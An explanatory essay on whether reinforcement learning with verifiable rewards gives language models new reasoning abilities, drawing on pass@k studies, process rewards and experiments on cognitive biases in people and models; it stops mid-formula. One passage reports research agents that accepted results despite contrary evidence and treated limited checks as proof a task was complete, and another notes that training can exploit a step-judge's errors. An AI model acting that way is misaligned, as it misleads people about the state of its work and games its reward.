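Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, to measure what a model can solve in many attempts. If each sample for a question is correct with probability p, the question's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions.

| Chance per sample | Pass@8 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
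| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%. If, after training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, both figures become 60%.

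Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at pass@128. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

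They concluded that RL concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. Two further results support this. The base models gave high probability to solutions written by the RL-trained models, although this was tested on only two problems. And a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did beat its base at every k, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success, and lucky guesses become more likely as k grows. Answers to the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of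 6 and 4 of 6. In this small sample, at least, guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' successes.

Some later results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original version of a small model could solve, within 64 samples, all 29 GSM8K problems that the model got right only after RL. But the original model was already right in 23.5% of single samples on these problems, so they were hardly beyond its ability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a developer's account of RL training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 19. The developer cancelled a longer run because of this result, but warned that it applied only to that training method.

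### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight sampled answers to a question is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that question can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other questions.

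In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems. The share of training problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed to solve a larger number that the original had solved.

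Part of that movement is chance. A problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples, so a second set of samples will sometimes include a solution even without training. Chance is a weaker objection to a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained only on questions with no right answer among the eight samples, using an algorithm that lowers the probability of every wrong answer. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on questions with more successes lowered it.

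The proposed method weights questions by how much pass@k could still improve. It mostly preserved the original model's pass@256 instead of raising it. Pass@256 stayed within half a point of the original on three benchmarks, and the ten-point gain on the fourth, AIME 2025, amounts to three problems.

### Evidence that RL can build new solutions

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from a task where experimenters controlled everything the model had learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the length limit, so the model had to combine several rules into one step,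 which never appeared in its training text.

Before RL, the network solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single rules, then began to merge them, and later reused the merged steps on new problems.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, when simplifying logical circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the model it started from rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also used a simplification that it had neither been shown nor needed in training, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

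The effect of RL still depended on what the model had learned beforehand. In the letter task, networks that had rarely seen several reductions in a row did not learn to merge them, even when they had seen as many reductions in total. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) similarly reports that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within reach. This would be expected, because problems that the model always solves or always fails produce groups with zero advantage, which give it no reward signal to learn from.

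Several 2026 results on practical tasks also favour new abilities:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 samples, 33 problems were solvable only after RL and 1 only before it. The original model was still catching up, however, and the gap had narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points since k = 128.
- *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information, and the trained agent solved more in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the base model would catch up later.
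- Cai and colleagues gave five models a few solutions from a stronger teacher, chosen for problems near the limit of what each model could solve, and then applied RL. Over three such rounds, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models'. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

Cai and colleagues' gain shows that a reward that had failed can succeed after a small change to what the model samples. The original error is therefore training-fixable by the definitions used here. Because the gain came from RL and the teacher together, it does not show that RL finds new solutions on its own.

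The two sides are partly describing the same process at different scales. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Each sample then has about a one in a million chance of being fully correct, so even 1,024 samples will almost never include a correct solution. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time. RL has only made steps the model already took more likely, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it could not solve before. It can learn this only if it can practise the steps with some success, on shorter problems or partly written solutions.

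The strongest models of 2026 have solved open mathematics problems whose solutions were not in any training text. Their training as a whole does not confine them to known solutions, so Yue and colleagues' findings should not be taken as a limit on what trained models can do. It is harder to tell how much RL contributed, because these models are far larger than those in the pass@k experiments, and many of them search with large teams of agents. Many also check their results automatically, and a system that can recognise a correct proof needs to produce it only once.

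### Primacy bias and prolonged training

A model may also learn slowly from hard questions that it does sometimes answer correctly. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to rely on what it learned early and to improve most where it was already good.

A first experiment showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In pretraining, some digits were much rarer than others. GRPO then rewarded correct classifications. The pretrained network's pass@k fell during RL when the training data were balanced or favoured the common digits, but the pass@k of a network that started from random parameters did not fall. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

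Nguyen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on easy mathematics problems, hard ones, or the full set. The table shows pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but improved on the original model by about a point at most. Extending the hard-only run to 2,048 steps was more informative. Overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easy problems, but it rose steadily on the problems that the original model had never solved. Chance could make some of those problems look newly solvable, but it would not make their number grow with training.

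This may explain why researchers disagree about prolonged training. An earlier project, ProRL, reported that long runs on varied tasks extended the range of problems a model could solve. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such gains appear mainly on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget. On familiar mathematics, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

Longer training alone does not reliably help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, average pass@8 went from 44.4% to 43.4% with 50% more training, while a method that replays earlier solutions reached 74.8% without the extra training.

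Nguyen and colleagues also found that RL changed models much less than supervised training did. A linear approximation around the original parameters closely predicted the RL-trained models' outputs but failed for the supervised ones. However, the models they compared had learned from different data, so the difference may not come from RL itself.

### How a flawed step survives

When a response does contain the right answer, the accuracy reward reinforces everything in it. Suppose a certain step appears in a fraction f of the responses to a question. Responses with the step are right with probability a, and those without it with probability b. The average reward is fa + (1 − f)b, so without GRPO's division, the average advantage of responses that contain the step is

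a − [fa + (1 − f)b] = (1 − f)(a − b).

Training makes a reasoning step more common when responses that use it are right more often than responses that don't, whether or not the step is valid. Suppose half the responses use an unjustified shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half attempt a full derivation and get it right 70% of the time because of arithmetic slips. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.75. The shortcut's average advantage is 0.80 − 0.75 = +0.05, so it becomes more common. If it were right only 60% of the time, its advantage would be −0.05 and it would become less common. If every response used it, its average advantage would be 0 because there would be no other responses to compare it with.

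The accuracy reward can therefore remove flawed steps that reduce accuracy, provided the model also samples something better. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this in the letter task, where they could check every step against the rules. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to copy the successful ones in full. With rejection fine-tuning, the model also copied invalid steps that happened to end in the right letter, and these remained common. GRPO kept them rare, because they appeared more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

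*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar case for ordinary mathematics. It proposes a stricter version of pass@k that counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. But RL may not improve the reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of RL on school arithmetic. The model's internal representation of reasoning errors stayed the same, and the only detectable change was at the final answer. The study covered only one small model and one task.

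### Doubt that does not predict errors

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether the behaviours that distinguish reasoning models are also the ones associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked whether each trace contained behaviours such as correcting an earlier step or expressing doubt. For each behaviour, they computed the "lift", the accuracy of traces with it minus the accuracy of traces without it.

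The first two columns of figures give the range across benchmarks, except in the last row, which covers only MATH-500. The third pools all the text-only language models. The fourth compares eight answers that the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B gave to the same question.

| Behaviour | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | Lift, in points | Lift on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 3–15% | 21–55% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
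| Testing hypotheses | 4–18% | 22–52% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 4–28% | 25–85% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Certainty that fits the reasoning | 68% | 66% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than ordinary ones. Across all questions, their traces with doubt were less accurate than those without, largely because hard questions produce both doubt and errors. But on the same question, traces with and without doubt were equally accurate. A user who sees "maybe" in a trace can therefore infer something about how hard the question is, but almost nothing about whether that attempt went wrong.

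The lift on a single question is a − b in the formula above. With a lift near zero, the accuracy reward neither encourages nor discourages expressions of doubt, so something else must have made them common. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3, an open model, after supervised training and before RL. The version trained on reasoning traces already expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the other. Models can therefore learn the habit by imitation, and the reward then does nothing to remove it. Self-correction, by contrast, had a large lift on the same question and often helped models recover from a mistake.

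The last row of the table is less reliable than it looks because the judge saw the correct answer when deciding whether a trace's certainty fitted its reasoning. Of the traces that passed, 99.6% had correct answers, so the label may partly measure whether the answer was correct. Rewarding the label directly might not produce the gain that its lift suggests.

### Scientific agents that ignore their evidence

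In science, how one reaches a conclusion matters as much as the conclusion. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight fields. The tasks included running molecular simulations, identifying unknown ions in a solution and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. For a sample of runs, a model labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief, and recorded how they connected.

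In 68% of these traces, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Only 26% contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence, and only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis.

Ignoring evidence is sometimes harmless. Agents did it most often, in 82% of traces, on tasks that only required carrying out a known procedure, and the best agents did those tasks well. But the rate was still 60% on tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses, where performance was much worse. Changing the software around the model made little difference. On the hypothesis-driven tasks, showing the agent the first steps of a successful run didn't help either. The agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

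Ríos-García and colleagues showed that a score for the final answer would miss these habits, but they did not vary the training, so they could not establish that final-answer rewards caused them. More recent agents have similar faults. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), experimenters removed the evidence for the expected answer from the data. Claude agents often noticed the loss but did not act on it, and their answers still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on open research problems and found that the agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence and treated limited checks as proof that a task was complete. An accuracy reward on such tasks would reinforce answers that do not depend on the evidence.

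### Scoring the steps

An obvious remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. This could also help with zero-advantage groups. If eight attempts all fail but two get more of the solution right, scoring each step gives those two a positive advantage. The model can then learn the first half of a solution before it has sampled a complete correct one.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school word problems. The two gave similar rates of wrong final answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on steps or a learned scorer that imitated it. The best system reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used learned scorers to choose among solutions,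 not to train the model that wrote them. From 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem, a scorer trained on human ratings of each step picked a right one for 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers.

Scoring each step introduces new errors. A program can compare a final answer with a known solution, but judging a step usually takes a person or another model. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, independently of one another, it will find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's labels matched those of three other judge models only 84% to 89% of the time. Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes, which DeepSeek gave as one reason for not using a learned step scorer on its R1 model. A judge that rewards visible doubt or self-correction would teach a model to write more of both, whether or not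 they improve its answers. The written steps may also have had no influence on the answer if the model had already settled on it.

Some methods avoid judging steps directly. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, so a mistake in the first usually makes the final answer wrong. On test chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% under ordinary RL. But a wrong method that produces the right intermediate number still passes.

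*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) scores reasoning by how much it helps a second model complete the task. Performance improved, and the reasoning averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 when the reward was only the second model's success, so the gain did not come from longer reasoning. But an invalid shortcut can also help the second model, so this reward does not ensure that the reasoning is valid.

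## Reasoning biases that incentives leave in people and in models

The accuracy reward does not penalize flawed steps that still lead to the right answer. Other reasoning habits repeatedly produce wrong answers, so a reward for being right should remove them. Psychologists and economists tested that idea on people, using money as the reward, decades before anyone tested it on language models.

### Base-rate neglect and anchoring

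Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something was before any evidence came in. In a standard test problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. When asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, people tend to answer far too high, often near 80%.

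Counting gives the right answer. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. That makes about 103 positive tests, so the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8/103, or about 7.8%.

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. An experimenter might randomly split people into two groups, then ask one group whether light takes more or less than 20 minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter and the other whether it takes more or less than 80 minutes. Both groups then give an exact estimate. The true figure is about 43 minutes. Without anchoring, the two groups' average estimates should be similar, but the second group's average is usually much higher.

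### Paying people for correct answers

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi for both errors and gave them two other tasks, the cognitive reflection test and the Wason selection task. The cognitive reflection test asks questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In the Wason task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the back". The students did one version with abstract cards and another about checking drinkers' ages in a bar.

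Each student first answered two questions on one bias without a bonus, then two on another bias with a bonus for a correct answer. In some sessions the bonus was 130 shillings ($1.30), a standard amount for such experiments. In others it was 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000. The researchers chose at random which sessions offered the larger bonus.

| Task | No bonus | Standard bonus | Very high bonus | Extra time, very high against standard |
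|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, given as counts | 25% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Card task, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card task, ages in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% |
| Anchoring (pull of the anchor) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 24% |

The first five rows give the approximate share of correct answers. The last row gives the rise in the estimate for each one-point rise in the anchor, so lower is better. A value of 0.5 means that moving the anchor from 20 to 80 raises the average estimate by 30 points.

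Students offered the very high bonus worked harder, spending 39% more time on the questions than students offered the standard bonus. But only the reflection test showed a statistically clear improvement, and about half the answers on it were still wrong. The data rule out a gain of more than 4 percentage points when base rates were given as percentages, but a gain of up to 18 points remains possible when they were given as counts. The researchers and students whom Enke and colleagues surveyed had expected performance to rise by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the very high one.

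The tasks differ in how easily a person can catch the mistake. A student who pauses over the answer 10 can see that a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 together. A student who answers 80% to the mammogram problem has no such quick check. Enke and colleagues conclude that many biases occur because people lack the right way to look at a problem, which they can't easily find by trying harder. Across all the tasks, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with a chance of answering correctly that was only about one percentage point higher.

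### Errors that more effort can cure

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), a review of 74 experiments by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, had already reached a similar conclusion. Pay most often made no difference to average performance, and it helped mainly in tasks where trying harder produces better answers, such as recalling items from memory. Enke and colleagues quote the review's finding that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives".

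In *Costs and Benefits of Judgment Errors* (1991), the psychologist Hal Arkes divides errors by their cause. Strategy-based errors arise when people use a quick method because a better one doesn't seem worth the effort. Association-based errors arise when one idea automatically brings others to mind. For example, knowing how an event turned out makes the outcome seem predictable in hindsight. Psychophysically based errors arise because people respond less and less to each additional unit of a quantity. Someone who has already lost a large sum on a failing project, for instance, barely feels the next loss and keeps spending.

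Arkes predicted that incentives would correct only strategy-based errors, because only those come from too little effort. For association-based errors, he recommended prompting people to think of reasons for the opposite conclusion, and for psychophysically based errors, he recommended describing the gains and losses differently.

The gain on the reflection test fits this prediction. Base-rate neglect fits the scheme less well, because trying harder may not help a student who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result. Camerer and Hogarth call such knowledge and skill "cognitive capital" and argue that the effect of pay depends on it.

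### How a training reward differs from pay

A bonus makes people try harder for a few minutes but doesn't otherwise change how they reason. A training reward changes the model's parameters, so it can teach the model a method it lacked. Each student in Nairobi answered two paid questions, while a model in training may answer thousands of base-rate problems and learn from the scores, much as a person would from a long course of graded exercises. The failure of paying people to remove their biases is therefore weak evidence that RL will fail to remove the same biases in models.

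A proper scoring rule gives a strong incentive to correct base-rate neglect. Under the Brier score, an answer of 80% to the mammogram problem has an expected penalty of about 0.59, compared with 0.07 for an answer of 7.8%. But the incentive has no effect when every sampled answer in a group is 80%, because each answer then has zero advantage.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an example of this obstacle. The task was to diagnose failures in AI model training. Supervised training on 1,200 worked examples nearly solved it, and 60 further steps of GRPO added 0.22 points on familiar problems, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, which probably left GRPO little to compare.

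### Tracing biases to pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether models acquire such biases in pretraining or in fine-tuning, which here means supervised training on instructions paired with good responses. They needed two models with different biases and chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data are public. The original fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored −0.32 and +0.50, respectively, on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

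These scores run from −1 to 1 and compare the answers to two versions of a prompt. For example, in one version the model plays a manager who must choose what percentage of a budget to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A positive score means the addition moved the model's answers in the direction typical of people, and zero means it had no effect. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases, 30 of them with a benchmark that Malberg and colleagues built.

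They first fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own data with three random seeds to measure how much the scores varied by chance. Individual scores moved noticeably, but the average over three seeds correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned model (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Then they swapped the data, fine-tuning OLMo on T5's instructions and T5 on OLMo's, again with three seeds each. Models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores if that data caused the biases, whereas each model should keep its pattern of biases after the swap if pretraining caused them.

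If each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and those with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. Models fine-tuned on the same data were 1.24 apart on average, and those fine-tuned on different data were 1.28 apart. Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data. The result was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

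However, the groups overlap a good deal. A model was only about 12% farther from models with different pretraining than from models with the same pretraining, so much of the variation came from something else. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, and the exchange can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the pretraining text.

The biases described as "planted" in the title may not appear until after fine-tuning. OLMo showed almost no belief bias before fine-tuning, with scores of 0.04 for valid arguments and 0.00 for invalid ones, but afterward its scores were −0.32 and 0.53. Pretraining still seems to determine which biases fine-tuning will bring out. Itzhak and colleagues did not use RL, so their experiment leaves open whether a reward for correct answers would remove these biases.

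### Base rates and anchors in recent models

Base-rate neglect has shrunk the most, at least on textbook problems. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave new base-rate problems to models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B. In one set, a test was positive for 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones, so the correct answers for base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% were 8%, 50% and 79%. Every model's answers were so close to correct that Jhang left base rates out of the planned significance tests.

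In a later pilot, Jhang wrote the problems as stories and switched reasoning off. Qwen3-8B now missed the right answer by an average of 30 percentage points across only four problems. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, missed by 11 points. Its error fell to 6 points when it was prompted to write down the starting probability and the effect of the evidence before answering. These models seem able to use the method but don't always do so when asked for just a number.

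RL that rewards correct answers may explain part of the improvement, because a base-rate problem has one right answer that a program can check. But Jhang did not compare any model before and after RL, and pretraining data also includes textbooks, where worked solutions to such problems are common.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Jhang asked models factual questions after mentioning a number from a random generator that was either 1.5 times the truth or the truth divided by 1.5. On a scale where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the number did, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, scored 0.95. A low score may reflect knowledge of the facts more than resistance to anchors, because a model that knows the answer doesn't need to guess.

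Anchoring persists in judgement questions. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Every model showed anchoring, and the anchor moved the average answer by about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found strong anchoring in negotiations between copies of the same frontier model.

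Kraishan also ran the nearest equivalent of Enke's experiment by varying how long an unchanged model thinks. The overall size of Claude Haiku 4.5's biases did not fall when it went from using no reasoning tokens to about 620 on average in the longest condition. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about a tenth. With so few questions, the reduction could be due to chance.

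Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to testing RL, because DeepSeek developed R1 by applying RL to V3's pretrained base. The average score across the six biases, ignoring direction, was 0.275 for R1 and 0.249 for V3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also found R1 slightly less rational than V3, although it found OpenAI's o1 more rational than GPT-4o. Both pairs are old, and the models in each pair differ in more than one stage of training.

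Kraishan's anchoring results are less clearly errors. A budget has no single correct size, and someone who asks about 74% may have a reason for choosing that number. Without a correct answer to compare against, a program also can't check the decision during training, so an accuracy reward can't directly discourage anchoring there.

### Biases that reverse or depend on the wording

Some models now show biases opposite to the human ones. People usually take more risks when outcomes are described as losses than when the same outcomes are described as gains. In Kraishan's tests, all seven models shifted the other way, by about a third of the scale on average. Jhang found a smaller reversal of hindsight bias. When told how a situation turned out and instructed to ignore it, four of the six model configurations rated that outcome slightly less likely than they had without knowing it. In both cases,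 information that should make no difference still changes the answer, so testing only for the human error will miss the problem.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* how much the wording can matter. They tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Its maker, TypeSafe, describes the training as RL for calibrated decisions. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that the reward is not public, but Antunes and colleagues describe an open imitation that uses "correct minus stated probability" as its reward. The average update from this reward follows the Brier score.

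Jev answered all 4,500 reflection questions correctly and showed only weak anchoring. When a shoplifting case began with an irrelevant roll of two dice, Jev's implied sentence was 0.3 months longer for a total of 9 than for a total of 3. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, the difference was 2.5 months.

Jev did much worse on the conjunction rule, under which two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. The classic test describes a woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Jev answered this correctly all 500 times. With a different person, job and activist group, it was wrong all 500 times and gave the correct option an average probability of about 2.5%. Across 30 more scenarios, 54% of its answers were wrong. It was right every time on eleven of them and wrong every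 time on nine. Jhang cites a study in which GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of judgements and people did in 58.5%.

Assigning a probability of 2.5% to the correct option incurs a Brier penalty of 0.95 out of a possible 1. If TypeSafe's reward resembles a proper score, training should have reduced such errors on any similar questions it scored, so it probably scored few of them. Success on the classic version may come from familiarity, since the problem and its answer appear in many articles, but the experiment can't establish that.

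Jev's probabilities also changed when its chosen answers barely did. In the classic framing problem, Jev chose the safe option in at least 97% of cases whether the text described gains or losses. But describing losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, describing losses lowered that probability by 11 points. An accuracy test on the chosen answers would have missed nearly all of this effect. The effect matters to any program that acts only when a probability exceeds a cutoff.

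### The pull of familiar text

Pretraining on text also biases models toward answers that are common in writing. McCoy and colleagues documented this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with tasks that have only one correct output, such as decoding a simple cipher or reversing a list of words. Accuracy depended strongly on how probable the correct output was as English. They created improbable outputs by changing one word of an ordinary sentence, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

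*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with RL to reason at length. o1 often did better than other models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on the improbable ones.

An accuracy reward might not remove this habit, because on ordinary text the habit is a correct use of base rates. Suppose a model decodes a word correctly 90% of the time and otherwise confuses "own" with "owl". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as common at that point in a sentence. When the decoded word looks like "owl", the odds in favour of "own" are (1,000 × 0.1) to (1 × 0.9), or about 111 to 1. Writing "own" would get more reward unless training included many sentences like the one about the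 owl. More accurate decoding, which longer reasoning can provide, would also solve the problem.

Later studies have found related biases in newer models. *The Illusion of Rationality* found that models in negotiations tended to open with common round-looking prices, whatever the item had cost the seller. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat one answer when many would do. They asked for a "random" item from each of 4,442 categories, 30 times per category, and then put each question into 30 everyday scenarios. After supervised training, Olmo-3-7B named the monarch every time they asked directly for a random popular butterfly, and in 93% of the scenarios. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in only 13% of the scenarios.

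This bias grew at every stage of training. The pretrained Olmo gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the questions. The figure rose to 35.8% after supervised training, 46.2% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 51.5% after RL on correct answers. Nearly all the growth was in answers that changed with the scenario. The share with answers that stayed the same after rewording, like the monarch, rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, and these answers were harder to remove with further training.

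RL contributed the least to this growth, about 5 points. Some increase would be expected, since an accuracy reward favours always giving the most likely answer, and a model may keep doing so on questions where variety would be better. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), RL hardly changed stereotyping, which a reward for correct answers also doesn't score. A small OLMo model's overall stereotype score was 0.599 before RL and 0.594 after 1,200 steps.

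### When the scorer has its own bias

In all these cases, a correct reward failed to remove a bias or never applied to it. Many other rewards can themselves be biased. No program can check whether a response is polite or helpful, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns which of two responses people prefer and then scores new responses during RL. It usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model and can inherit that model's preferences.

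In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human preferences, and the top answer was a variant of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

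The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. Two reward models by another group still differed clearly after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

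Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, and the study measured scores for single words without using them to train a language model. But the effect of such a reward is easy to calculate. In the standard form of this training, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β × reward),

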